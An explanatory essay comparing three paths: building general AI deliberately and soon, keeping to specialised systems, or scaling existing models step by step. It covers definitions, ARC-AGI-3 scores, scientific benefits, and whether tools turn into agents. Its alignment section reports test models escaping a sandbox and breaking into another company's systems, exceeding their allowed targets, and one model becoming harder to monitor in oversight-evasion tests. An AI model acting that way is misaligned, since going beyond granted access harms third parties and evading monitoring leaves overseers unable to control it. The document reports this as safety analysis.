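# Whether to build general AI deliberately and soon, keep to specialised systems, or make existing models safe step by step

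## What is being chosen between

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means an AI that can do or learn most kinds of intellectual work that people do. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build one. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should, what kind of system to build, and how soon. Some think humanity needs a general AI and that engineers should build it quickly, designing it for safety from the start instead of developing it from today's commercial models. Others would build only AI for single tasks, some would keep enlarging existing models while fixing each version's faults, and some would stop development.

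### The terms

A specialised (or narrow) system is an AI built for one kind of task. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) includes speech recognisers and programs that predict how proteins fold among its examples. A chess engine is another clear example because it can beat any human player but cannot draft a letter.

No system is accepted by everyone as general AI, and the definitions differ enough to matter. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long aimed to build what its charter calls "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because OpenAI's definition is about output and ARC Prize's is about learning, a system that arrived with the routines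 of every profession already stored in it, but learned new ones very slowly, could meet the first and fail the second. A system that met both might work as a tax lawyer this year and learn marine biology the next, from about as much reading and practice as a good student needs. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term gives an illusion of consensus. They object to OpenAI's definition in particular because it turns scientific and social questions into purely economic ones.

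Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview that the term AGI arose in reaction to "narrow AI", not because anybody had a precise end state to describe. That would explain much of the trouble people have had saying when they have reached AGI.

Superintelligence means an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at a system more capable than large organisations of humans, such as a single system that out-researched an entire pharmaceutical company. They caution that even such a system might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

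A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Today's are large neural networks trained on text, images and code. A recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026. The leading model changes quickly. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

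People call such a model an agent when it takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal, rather than only answering questions. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to access. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a real improvement, but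 OpenAI measured it itself and was testing for a failure it already knew about. According to Fried, OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

The debate involves two kinds of danger. Background risk is the danger from disease, war or other technologies that accumulates each year without general AI. Advocates of speed often point out that about 130,000 people die every day of illnesses related to ageing. Transition risk is the one-off danger that launching general AI itself ends in catastrophe, for instance because the system pursues a goal its makers never intended and they cannot switch it off. The AI researcher Joscha Bach has compared the two in a quip that there is perhaps a 10% chance that people die if we build AGI, and a 100% chance that they die if we don't. The quip illustrates the two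 risks well, but it is a bad argument because it treats the death of each person in turn as equal to the death of everyone at once, which leaves out all later generations. It also compares building with never building, when most of the disagreement is about whether to build now or later.

### Why "current narrow systems" is a dated phrase

Keeping only specialised AI would now require companies to withdraw or restrict products that people already use. Ten years ago, when every working AI was narrow, proposing to "stay with current narrow systems" meant leaving things as they were. Astra, by contrast, can fill in a draft tax return and lay out a printed circuit board, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes how Astra's successor builds valuation workbooks and drafts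 legal work.

Even sceptics accept that language models (networks trained to continue text) can do a wide range of tasks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in a 2023 essay that these models still use a narrow method, but that their training data is so vast that their behaviour looks general. Kriuk calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". He separates three properties: covering many tasks, adapting to a new task without a human retuning the system, and changing one's own structure to suit the problem. In his view, increasing scale has worked very well for the first and partly for the second, but has contributed almost nothing to the third.

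Goertzel went further and predicted that GPT-5 or GPT-6 would almost certainly still be unable to make sizeable creative leaps beyond their training data. He named three weak points of language models: real invention, highly novel situations, and long chains of careful original reasoning. For example, he thought a model trained only on music up to 1900 would never come up with jazz. Later results count against his point about long reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, and Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. His point about invention is harder to settle, because proving a conjecture that people had already stated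 is different from inventing a genre.

### Whether any of today's models is a general AI

The most direct evidence on novelty comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test introduced in the paper of the same name (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026). It consists of small turn-based games that the system has never seen and that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, model how the game behaves, and plan. People can solve all of the games.

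GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores dated 3 September 2026, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that earlier work stays available. The two scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

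So most of the gap seems to come from memory. OpenAI had found the same thing in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, which is a reason to use the higher figure when measuring what the whole system can do. For comparing companies, the lower figure is fairer because rival developers cannot use that harness, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes. By either figure, Astra learns unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

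Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, and left users to judge whether Astra qualifies. Greg Kamradt, who heads ARC Prize, called Astra the best model his group had ever tested but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When the group launched its test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the open-endedness of the world. The evidence is also mixed on OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, and that Astra's ranking fell on a test built from real tasks in 44 occupations.

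Newer models have not ended the argument. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. On another test, which used questions about real spreadsheets and reports, the company says the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A human analyst with that level of reliability would soon lose the job. The best models of late 2026 can fairly be described as general in range but inconsistent in reliability, and whether that counts as AGI depends mostly on the definition one chose beforehand.

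### Four options

Goertzel prefers to build general AI soon and by deliberate design. Deliberate design means choosing an architecture for its safety properties before building it, rather than correcting a trained model afterwards. His own candidate, OpenCog Hyperon, combines neural networks with logic and evolutionary program search.

A society could instead keep to specialised tools, such as protein predictors and weather models, each built and checked for its purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come close to this position when they ask researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. But their objection is about goals, and a specific goal might still require a broad model.

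The industry already takes the step-by-step approach, in which developers scale existing models while testing, releasing and correcting each version before the next. In 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and shipped GPT-6.2 in November.

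The remaining option is to halt. In *AI #197* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that nobody has good grounds to think we could make a superintelligence that does what we want, or a good plan even for one that did. He concludes that to keep trying to build it would be "kind of insane". A halt can be a pause of months or a ban with no end date. It can also cover only the largest models, which brings it close to the option of keeping to specialised tools.

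### The case for building soon, taken apart

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Goertzel (2023) replied in *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, which is still the most compact case for a designed general AI. He wrote that large language models are not AGI and cannot become it, though they may serve as components of one. He wanted open, democratically governed projects to build real AGI and "move faster than Big Tech", rather than a petition or a ban. He had a stake in this answer because he leads such projects through SingularityNET and the OpenCog Foundation, but he has also held these views for decades.

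The essay runs together four claims that are worth pulling apart:

1. General AI is needed for the benefits. Some goods of enormous value, such as an end to the diseases of ageing, are out of reach without it.
2. General AI is needed for protection. Some dangers to civilisation are such that nothing less can guard against them.
3. General AI is safer if designed. An architecture chosen for its safety properties carries less transition risk than a scaled-up and corrected commercial model.
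4. General AI is better early. Its arrival sooner leaves humanity better off than its arrival later.

On benefits, Goertzel wrote that even a slightly superhuman AGI could greatly reduce those 130,000 daily deaths. On protection, he was more guarded in 2023, when he said that AGI could engineer vaccines against bioweapons and shields against meteors, which falls short of saying that only AGI could protect us. By 2026, in an interview with Shapira titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he had moved closer to that claim, saying that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop the species from destroying itself. On design, he holds that compassion will not appear automatically in every AGI, and that builders must put it into the architecture and into the system's early experience with people. On timing, he argued that a pause gives the lead to whoever ignores it.

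He has changed his mind about how dangerous the rivals are. The 2023 essay compared the threats from language models to those from Reddit or TikTok. In the 2026 interview he says that AI below human level could kill everybody, for example through faulty code connected to weapons systems. This weakens the reply to the pause letter, because that reply depended partly on what the signatories wanted to pause being harmless.

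None of the four claims entails another. Someone can accept the benefits claim but reject the protection claim if they think ageing is too complex for specialised tools, while vaccines, treaties and better laboratory security could deal with the dangers. A person can also believe that designed systems would be safer and conclude that we should wait for them, because good designs take time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of a halt, once held roughly this view. Goertzel recalls that around the turn of the century Yudkowsky believed he knew how to build a beneficial superintelligence, and came to Goertzel's company to tell the staff to stop what they were doing. Conversely, someone can want general AI early and see no need for a special design, because they think releasing imperfect models teaches developers and the public how to handle them.

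Although the claims are independent, the timing claim draws much of its support from the others. The daily deaths mentioned earlier add up to about 47 million a year, or roughly 0.6% of everyone alive. If a successful general AI would end those deaths at once, then counting only people now living, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the transition risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Without the benefits claim, this reason not to wait disappears. If future generations count too, a much smaller gain in safety justifies the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off in detail. Goertzel's competitive reason for haste depends instead on the design claim, because hurrying to be first is worthwhile only if one's own system is the safer one.

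The table shows where the people named so far stand. OpenAI's entries are based on its conduct and on its chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the upside of AGI is too great for society to stop its development forever. Yudkowsky's are based on Goertzel's description of his views. A dash means the works discussed here take no side.

| | Needed for the benefits | Needed for protection | Safer if designed | Better early |
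|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Yes | Probably ("may be the only way") | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Largely yes | – | No, to judge by its practice | Yes, with delays when tests give cause |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | No; they prefer many specific goals | – | – | – |
| Yudkowsky | – | – | Yes, but the theory it needs does not exist yet | No |
| Mowshowitz | – | – | – | No |

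## Whether specialised systems can deliver the benefits

Hardly anyone disputes that a general AI that did what people wanted would be useful. The stronger claim is that the greatest benefits require one, and whether that is true depends on what a large, well-funded set of specialised systems could supply instead.

### What generality is supposed to add

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give one of the fullest lists of AGI's potential benefits in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They consider a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and expect it to raise living standards, speed up science, and give ordinary people the kind of expert help that only large institutions can now afford. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that if AGI lifted the whole world to a respectable standard of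 living by rich-country measures, world output would rise about tenfold, and the extra income would have a present value of about $13,500 trillion. They also report that 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text even before the pandemic, and that world output in 2100 would be 56% higher than on current trends if every child reached basic skills.

These numbers measure how large the benefits are, but not whether achieving them requires general AI. Several of Shah and colleagues' examples of what AI has already done in science come from specialised systems. One is a neural network for materials that found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Another predicts the effects of small changes in proteins, which helps geneticists diagnose rare disorders. Their best example from education, though, is a general model. In a large controlled experiment,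 practising with GPT-4 improved people's performance on maths problems from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A society that kept only specialised systems could probably still make most of the crystal discoveries but would lose much of the benefit of AI tutoring, because a good tutor has to follow a confused child's explanation in ordinary language, and a system that can do that is already fairly broad.

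Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, makes a more ambitious argument. When he pitched the company to investors in 2010, the plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He thought science had too many big questions for one lifetime, so he wanted to build a tool that would help with all of them. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls some problems, such as protein structure, fusion and materials design, "root nodes" because solving them opens up new branches of research. He also expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant fields. A system that covered every field would have an obvious advantage there over specialised systems that each covered one.

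Hassabis's criteria for choosing problems at DeepMind show why a dedicated system can't tackle everything. The problem has to be a search through a huge number of combinations, with a clear score to optimise and enough data, or a good enough simulator, to learn which combinations look promising. Protein structure met all three criteria. An average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, biologists had worked out about 150,000 real structures over several decades, and the score came from physics, because a protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. Hassabis would also like to know what time is, but that question has no such data or score, so somebody first has to turn it into a problem that has them. He calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and says that AI systems can't yet do it.

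This is the best scientific argument for generality, but it fits poorly with his own forecast. He told Fortune (2026) that in 10 to 15 years AI will have brought a "new golden era of discovery", with personalised medicine and new materials for solar power or fusion. Yet he told Manyika that for the next decade or so human experts will still supply the hypotheses, with AI as a tool that makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. If both forecasts are right, a good part of the golden era will arrive while people are still supplying the hypotheses. General AI might then extend that era enormously, but wouldn't be needed for it to begin.

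### The case for specialists

Defenders of specialised systems can accept that a self-improving general AI could do things no collection of narrow tools ever would, and still think that self-driving cars, cheaper energy and cures for most diseases add up to a very good future. Most of the technology people rely on is already specialised, and nobody thinks we have run out of uses for it. People still disagree about how much specialised systems could deliver, and with what drawbacks.

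Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that specialists would do the work better. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of the four authors. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. A method does well on some class of problems because its built-in assumptions fit that class, and it does worse on other classes as a result. They add that computing power is finite, so a system that spreads it over unrelated tasks has less for each.

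The theorem gives less support than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, including countless ones that have no pattern and that nobody wants an AI to solve. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so one method can be good at many of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument from how networks are trained. When one network learns several tasks, the examples for each task change its internal settings, or parameters. Learning one task helps with another if both push the parameters the same way, but if they push in opposite directions or compete for limited capacity, performance on both can get worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each input to a different subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as a form of specialisation. They expect that a system that had to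 both predict protein structures and fold laundry would be worse at proteins than a specialist system, unless it rebuilt such a specialist inside itself.

A natural objection to specialised systems comes from the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson and distinguish using human knowledge of proteins from concentrating a system on proteins. They argue that although designers will need less and less biology to build a protein predictor, the predictor will still benefit from devoting its capacity to proteins. That seems right, but training on other things might also teach a system something useful about proteins, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

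Hassabis and Elon Musk dispute a different part of the argument, the claim that human intelligence isn't really general. Hassabis thinks a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little of all three to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible tasks. This dispute matters little to the choice between systems, because Hassabis agrees that no practical system can be the best at everything. And the "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do. On a definition based on learning, such as ARC Prize's, that would be a general AI. Their paper is therefore a decent argument for leaving the final work to specialised systems, but not for avoiding building a general learner.

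*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to specialised systems. It proposes "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one domain. To build each model, developers collect good sources such as textbooks, research articles and a company's internal reports. They write down the domain's structure, for instance as a knowledge graph, which is a map of facts and the relations between them. They use that structure to generate practice problems with verifiable answers, and train the model on those. Another small model acts as a router. When someone asks it to evaluate a new drug, it sends one part of the question to a legal model and another to a biochemistry model, then combines their answers.

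Most of the advantages that Belova and colleagues expect are practical. Running AI models now uses more energy than training them, and models that reason at length before answering use far more computing power per question. A society of small specialist models would run only the few that a question needs, which Belova and colleagues expect to cut energy use by orders of magnitude. Some of the specialists could run on a phone. An organisation could validate each one separately and replace one without retraining the rest. But somebody has to build all those specialists, and many fields have neither a ready-made knowledge graph nor the money to make one.

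The router is the weak point. To split up a question about a drug, it needs enough legal and biochemical knowledge to identify which parts matter and to detect when the two answers conflict. The cross-disciplinary problems that Hassabis cares about would depend most on the router, which has the least expertise of any component. A better router would help, and Belova and colleagues think that a growing society could approach the breadth of AGI, though it might then no longer count as a set of specialised systems.

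### Whether narrow tools are easier to check

Apart from accuracy and cost, people may prefer a narrow tool because they can find out how often it goes wrong. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. For example, before developers can build a system that compares two photographs of faces, they have to define a right answer, which is whether the photographs show the same person. They gather labelled examples and measure how often the system errs. They can also compare its error rates for different ethnic groups and vary the inputs to see what drove a result. The system outputs only a match score, so it's also clear where its contribution ends and the officer's responsibility begins.

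Suppose an officer asks a general model to summarise a witness statement. Many summaries would be acceptable, and a misleading one might contain only true sentences but leave out the detail that mattered. The wording can also be subtly biased, for example if the model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". The model will explain its summary fluently when asked, but experiments have found that such explanations often don't reflect what determined the output. To catch errors, a supervisor must go back to the statement and work out what the summary should contain, which takes up the time the tool was meant to save.

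Several narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, including face recognition and scores that predict reoffending. Relins and Birks don't claim that narrow tools are safe, but they point out that researchers were able to measure those failures. They recommend using a narrow tool wherever one is viable, and pausing police use of general models in operations until someone has worked out how to evaluate them for that purpose. They concede that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the training data don't exist, the task is too new, or development costs too much.

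Their argument is a problem for the societies of specialists. They think that if any step of a process uses a general-purpose model, people should test the whole process as general-purpose. Belova and colleagues describe their router as a lightweight general-purpose model. Validating each specialist on its own would still be worthwhile, but it wouldn't catch errors that arise when the router divides a question or combines the answers badly.

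The argument is weaker where someone can check the answer independently of the system that produced it. If a general model proposes a new crystal, a chemist can try to make it. If it proposes a proof, mathematicians can check the steps. The argument is strongest for summaries, assessments and advice, which are also the tasks for which specialised substitutes are hardest to build.

### Four fields compared

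| Field | Kind of system ahead in 2025–26 | How people judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Specialised | Agreement with structures measured in the laboratory |
| Weather forecasting | Specialised | Agreement with the weather that followed |
| Drug discovery | No clear leader | Whether the drug works in patients |
| Mathematics | General | Whether the proof is correct |

Protein structure prediction is the best case for specialised systems. AlphaFold predicts a structure in seconds, to roughly atomic accuracy, where biologists used to need expensive equipment and a lot of time. DeepMind ran it on all 200 million known proteins and released the results for free. Hassabis says three million researchers use them. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins interact in pairs with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs.

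DeepMind, nevertheless, no longer organises its scientists around single grand challenges. It now also builds systems on Gemini, its general model, to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the lab had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to other projects and nearly a quarter of the full-time ones had left the company.

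Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its original task and that outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. Those are good reasons to reassign a team whether or not Gemini predicts structures any better, so the reorganisation doesn't show that general models have overtaken specialised ones in biology. An article on the website traeai states that no agent can yet predict a protein's fold without AlphaFold's help. The site is a weak source for such a sweeping claim, but the claim fits what Hassabis told Semafor in January 2025. He expected one general model to cover everything eventually, and said that biology still needed more specialised systems.

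So biology has moved partway towards general models, which have started to propose hypotheses and organise the work, while specialised models still make the predictions. Before Gemini existed, The Decoder described a similar idea from Hassabis, in which a central model directs each query to the right specialised tool.

Weather forecasting has moved less towards general models. DeepMind's GenCast, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, is a network trained only on weather records. Its developers compared it with the European weather centre's leading ensemble, a set of physics simulations that start from slightly different conditions, and found GenCast more accurate on 97% of the measures they tested. A language model would probably add little at this step, because the inputs and outputs are grids of temperature, pressure and wind, and reading the internet teaches a system little about how those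 change from hour to hour. A general model could be more useful afterwards, when a farmer wants to know what to do about the forecast.

In drug discovery, specialised and general systems do different jobs, so they cannot be ranked on a common measure. Specialised models help to find molecules that bind to a chosen protein. Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of DeepMind, does this work and has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly. General models help with an earlier step, choosing which protein or mechanism to target. Google's AI Co-Scientist generates hypotheses for researchers, and a Stanford geneticist who tested it early on compared using it to consulting the oracle of Delphi. Anthropic launched a product for biology and drug discovery in 2026. A tester's enthusiasm and a list of commercial partners are weak evidence about whether patients will get better drugs. A useful comparison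 would follow drug candidates from each kind of system through clinical trials, which would take years.

In mathematics, by contrast, progress shifted from specialised systems to general models. Early successes came from specialised provers such as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solved geometry problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad by pairing a learned model with a program that deduces consequences in a formal language made for geometry. By 2025 Deep Think, a version of Gemini, had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A year later, according to OpenAI, general models had moved from competition questions to research problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

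OpenAI's latest claims are much larger but unconfirmed. The company announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as the management scholar Gautam Mukunda recounts in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In October 2026 OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind that claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Until mathematicians outside the company confirm the results, neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the manuscripts should count for much in comparing specialised and general systems, though the shift from specialised provers to general models doesn't depend on them.

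Mathematics has shifted from specialised systems to general models, but weather forecasting hasn't. Mukunda points out that AI does best where there are plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Both fields have all of these, so they can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that mathematicians write their knowledge down in words and symbols, which overlap heavily with the text and code that general models learn from. A hard proof may also need a method from a distant branch of mathematics. Weather records and protein structures have much less in common with the rest of a general model's training data. If that's right, general models will overtake specialised systems first in fields whose knowledge is mostly in writing, and later, if at all, in fields whose knowledge is mostly in measurements. However, four cases are limited evidence for a general rule.

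### The bottleneck objection

Some sceptics think that the choice between general and specialised systems matters less than both sides suppose, because a lack of intelligence isn't the main obstacle to most benefits. Mukunda's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Likewise, a cure for cancer requires experiments on living things, which take years to respond however clever the researcher is.

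The standard way to express this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Imagine a drug that takes ten years to develop, with four years of analysis and six of experiments and trials. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A specialised system that made the analysis ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. A general AI that made it a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over 6. On these assumptions nearly all of the available benefit comes from the first system, and the second saves less than five months more.

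Mukunda uses the objection against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Amodei had himself asked which other inputs become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He noted that particle physicists already have many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

The Manhattan Project is a weaker example than it looks, because a task's share of the cost doesn't measure its share of the difficulty. Physicists and engineers had to work out how to separate uranium before anyone could build a plant for it, and better ideas might have made the plants cheaper. The drug calculation has a similar problem because it treats the six years as fixed, when much of the hope for AI in medicine is that it will shorten them.

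AlphaFold has already removed one laboratory step for many researchers, who can look up a predicted structure instead of spending months or years measuring it. Hassabis wants to repeat this with a virtual cell, a simulation that would let biologists explore ideas on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster, and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. A virtual cell would be a serious reply to the bottleneck objection, but it would do little to support the case for general AI, because Hassabis plans to get there with specialised systems, starting with AlphaFold and moving through models of molecular pathways to a model of a yeast cell.

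The reply that does depend on generality is that a general AI could do much of the work around the experiments. Shah and colleagues describe systems that would read whole fields of literature, pool data from many laboratories, and design experiments for robots to carry out. A general AI could also draft the trial protocol and the application to the regulator. It might also choose better candidates for testing. If better choices raised the success rate from, say, one candidate in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, although each would take as long as before. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate in this way. Nobody has yet measured by how much, or whether a general system would improve it more than a specialised one.

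The bottlenecks differ widely between the four fields. Mathematics needs almost no physical experiments, so general models can bring gains quickly, and even Mukunda thinks the steep curve is real there. A weather forecast is useful the same day if someone acts on it. A biologist can use a protein structure at once, but it may take years to help a patient. New drugs take the longest to deliver benefits, and they are also the field where the evidence is least clear about which kind of AI would help more.

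Relins and Birks argue that a general model saves no time if a police force or a hospital must redo the model's analysis to trust it. A narrow tool with a known error rate may then be more useful in practice, even though it does fewer things. General systems have the advantage where the benefit comes from covering many kinds of work. Russell's tenfold rise in output would need AI to help with ordinary work across most of the economy, and building and maintaining a separate system for every kind of task could easily cost more than the work is worth. Specialised systems seem less likely to deliver this than any other benefit on DeepMind's list.

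It is harder to judge whether specialised systems could deliver treatments for the diseases of ageing, which matter most to Goertzel's case. These diseases don't yet meet Hassabis's conditions for a dedicated system, because researchers have no large stock of successful treatments to learn from and no agreed measure of success. People could break the problem into parts that do meet the conditions, as biologists did when they singled out protein structure. A general AI might do this faster, or find early signs in the blood that let doctors judge a treatment in months instead of decades. It could help far more than specialised systems if the obstacle is mostly a shortage of good ideas, but might help only slightly more if the obstacle is mostly the wait to see whether treated people stay healthy.

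## Whether specialised systems would stay specialised

A society that chose specialised systems would also have to keep them specialised, and some people who favour general AI think it couldn't do so for long. They expect users and companies to keep making narrow tools broader and more independent until somebody has a general AI built with little thought for safety, so they think a careful project should get there first. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests, as a possible conclusion, that people will build agents whatever regulators prefer, so it may be better to have them early, before there are language models that plan well and large stocks of unused computing power for the agents to exploit.

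Pressure to make specialised systems more general could come from users who gain by letting a tool act without them, from the economics of training, or from combining many specialised systems. A rule that stopped one of these could easily leave the others in place.

### Taking the human out of the loop

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, for assuming that a general AI would have to be an agent. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Tools and agents both use the available data to calculate which action scores highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives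 to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out.

Karnofsky's "tool-AGI" could advise on anything but would not act autonomously. He thought it would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, because nothing in its instructions would reward it for misleading anyone. He also expected AGI to take this form by default, since nearly all software could already run as a tool.

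Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in any competition. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule applied to drug development above. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the program's speed, so a trading firm that keeps human overseers will lose to one that doesn't.

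In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the program gradually took over more of the play. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the human picked among them. Branwen writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, sometimes just a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution had shrunk to preparing openings.

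Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to consult, so it learns more from the same effort, much as a medical trial that adapts to early results can finish sooner than one with a fixed plan. An agent can also always choose just to answer, as a tool does, so it should perform at least as well.

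That argument proves less than it seems to, and is weaker than the economic one, because Branwen counts many things as actions. One of his examples is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. When a weather model gives more weight to a developing storm, it isn't doing anything a forecaster would want to approve first. Systems may well need to control their own computation to become very capable, but that doesn't mean they need permission to send emails or move money.

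Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts the economic argument for letting AI make fast decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but doubts that it applies to strategy. A government has days or months to choose a strategy, and an AI good enough to make an excellent choice could also offer a list of excellent options. Leaders would lose little by making the choice themselves, so he expects them to do so.

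But people can keep the final decision and still stop exercising judgement. Branwen points out that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and lose the skill to check it, like drivers who follow their satnav. *Tools want to become agents* considers someone who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. A leader who has followed the last hundred recommendations will probably follow that one too.

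### One broad model or many narrow ones

Users aren't the only source of pressure. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* gives the simplest economic reason, which is that a separate AI for every task would cost too much. Suppose a specialised model costs *c* to build from scratch, while a broad model costs *B* once and then *a* to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the broad model is cheaper when

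*n* > *B* / (*c* − *a*).

If the broad model costs $1 billion, adapting it to each task costs $500,000, and each specialist costs $10 million, the broad model is cheaper overall once there are at least 106 tasks. So a company serving the whole economy would choose the broad model, though one serving a single industry might stay with specialists. This assumes that the broad model does each job about as well as a specialist. AISafety.info also lists this condition, and Goldfeder and colleagues dispute that it holds.

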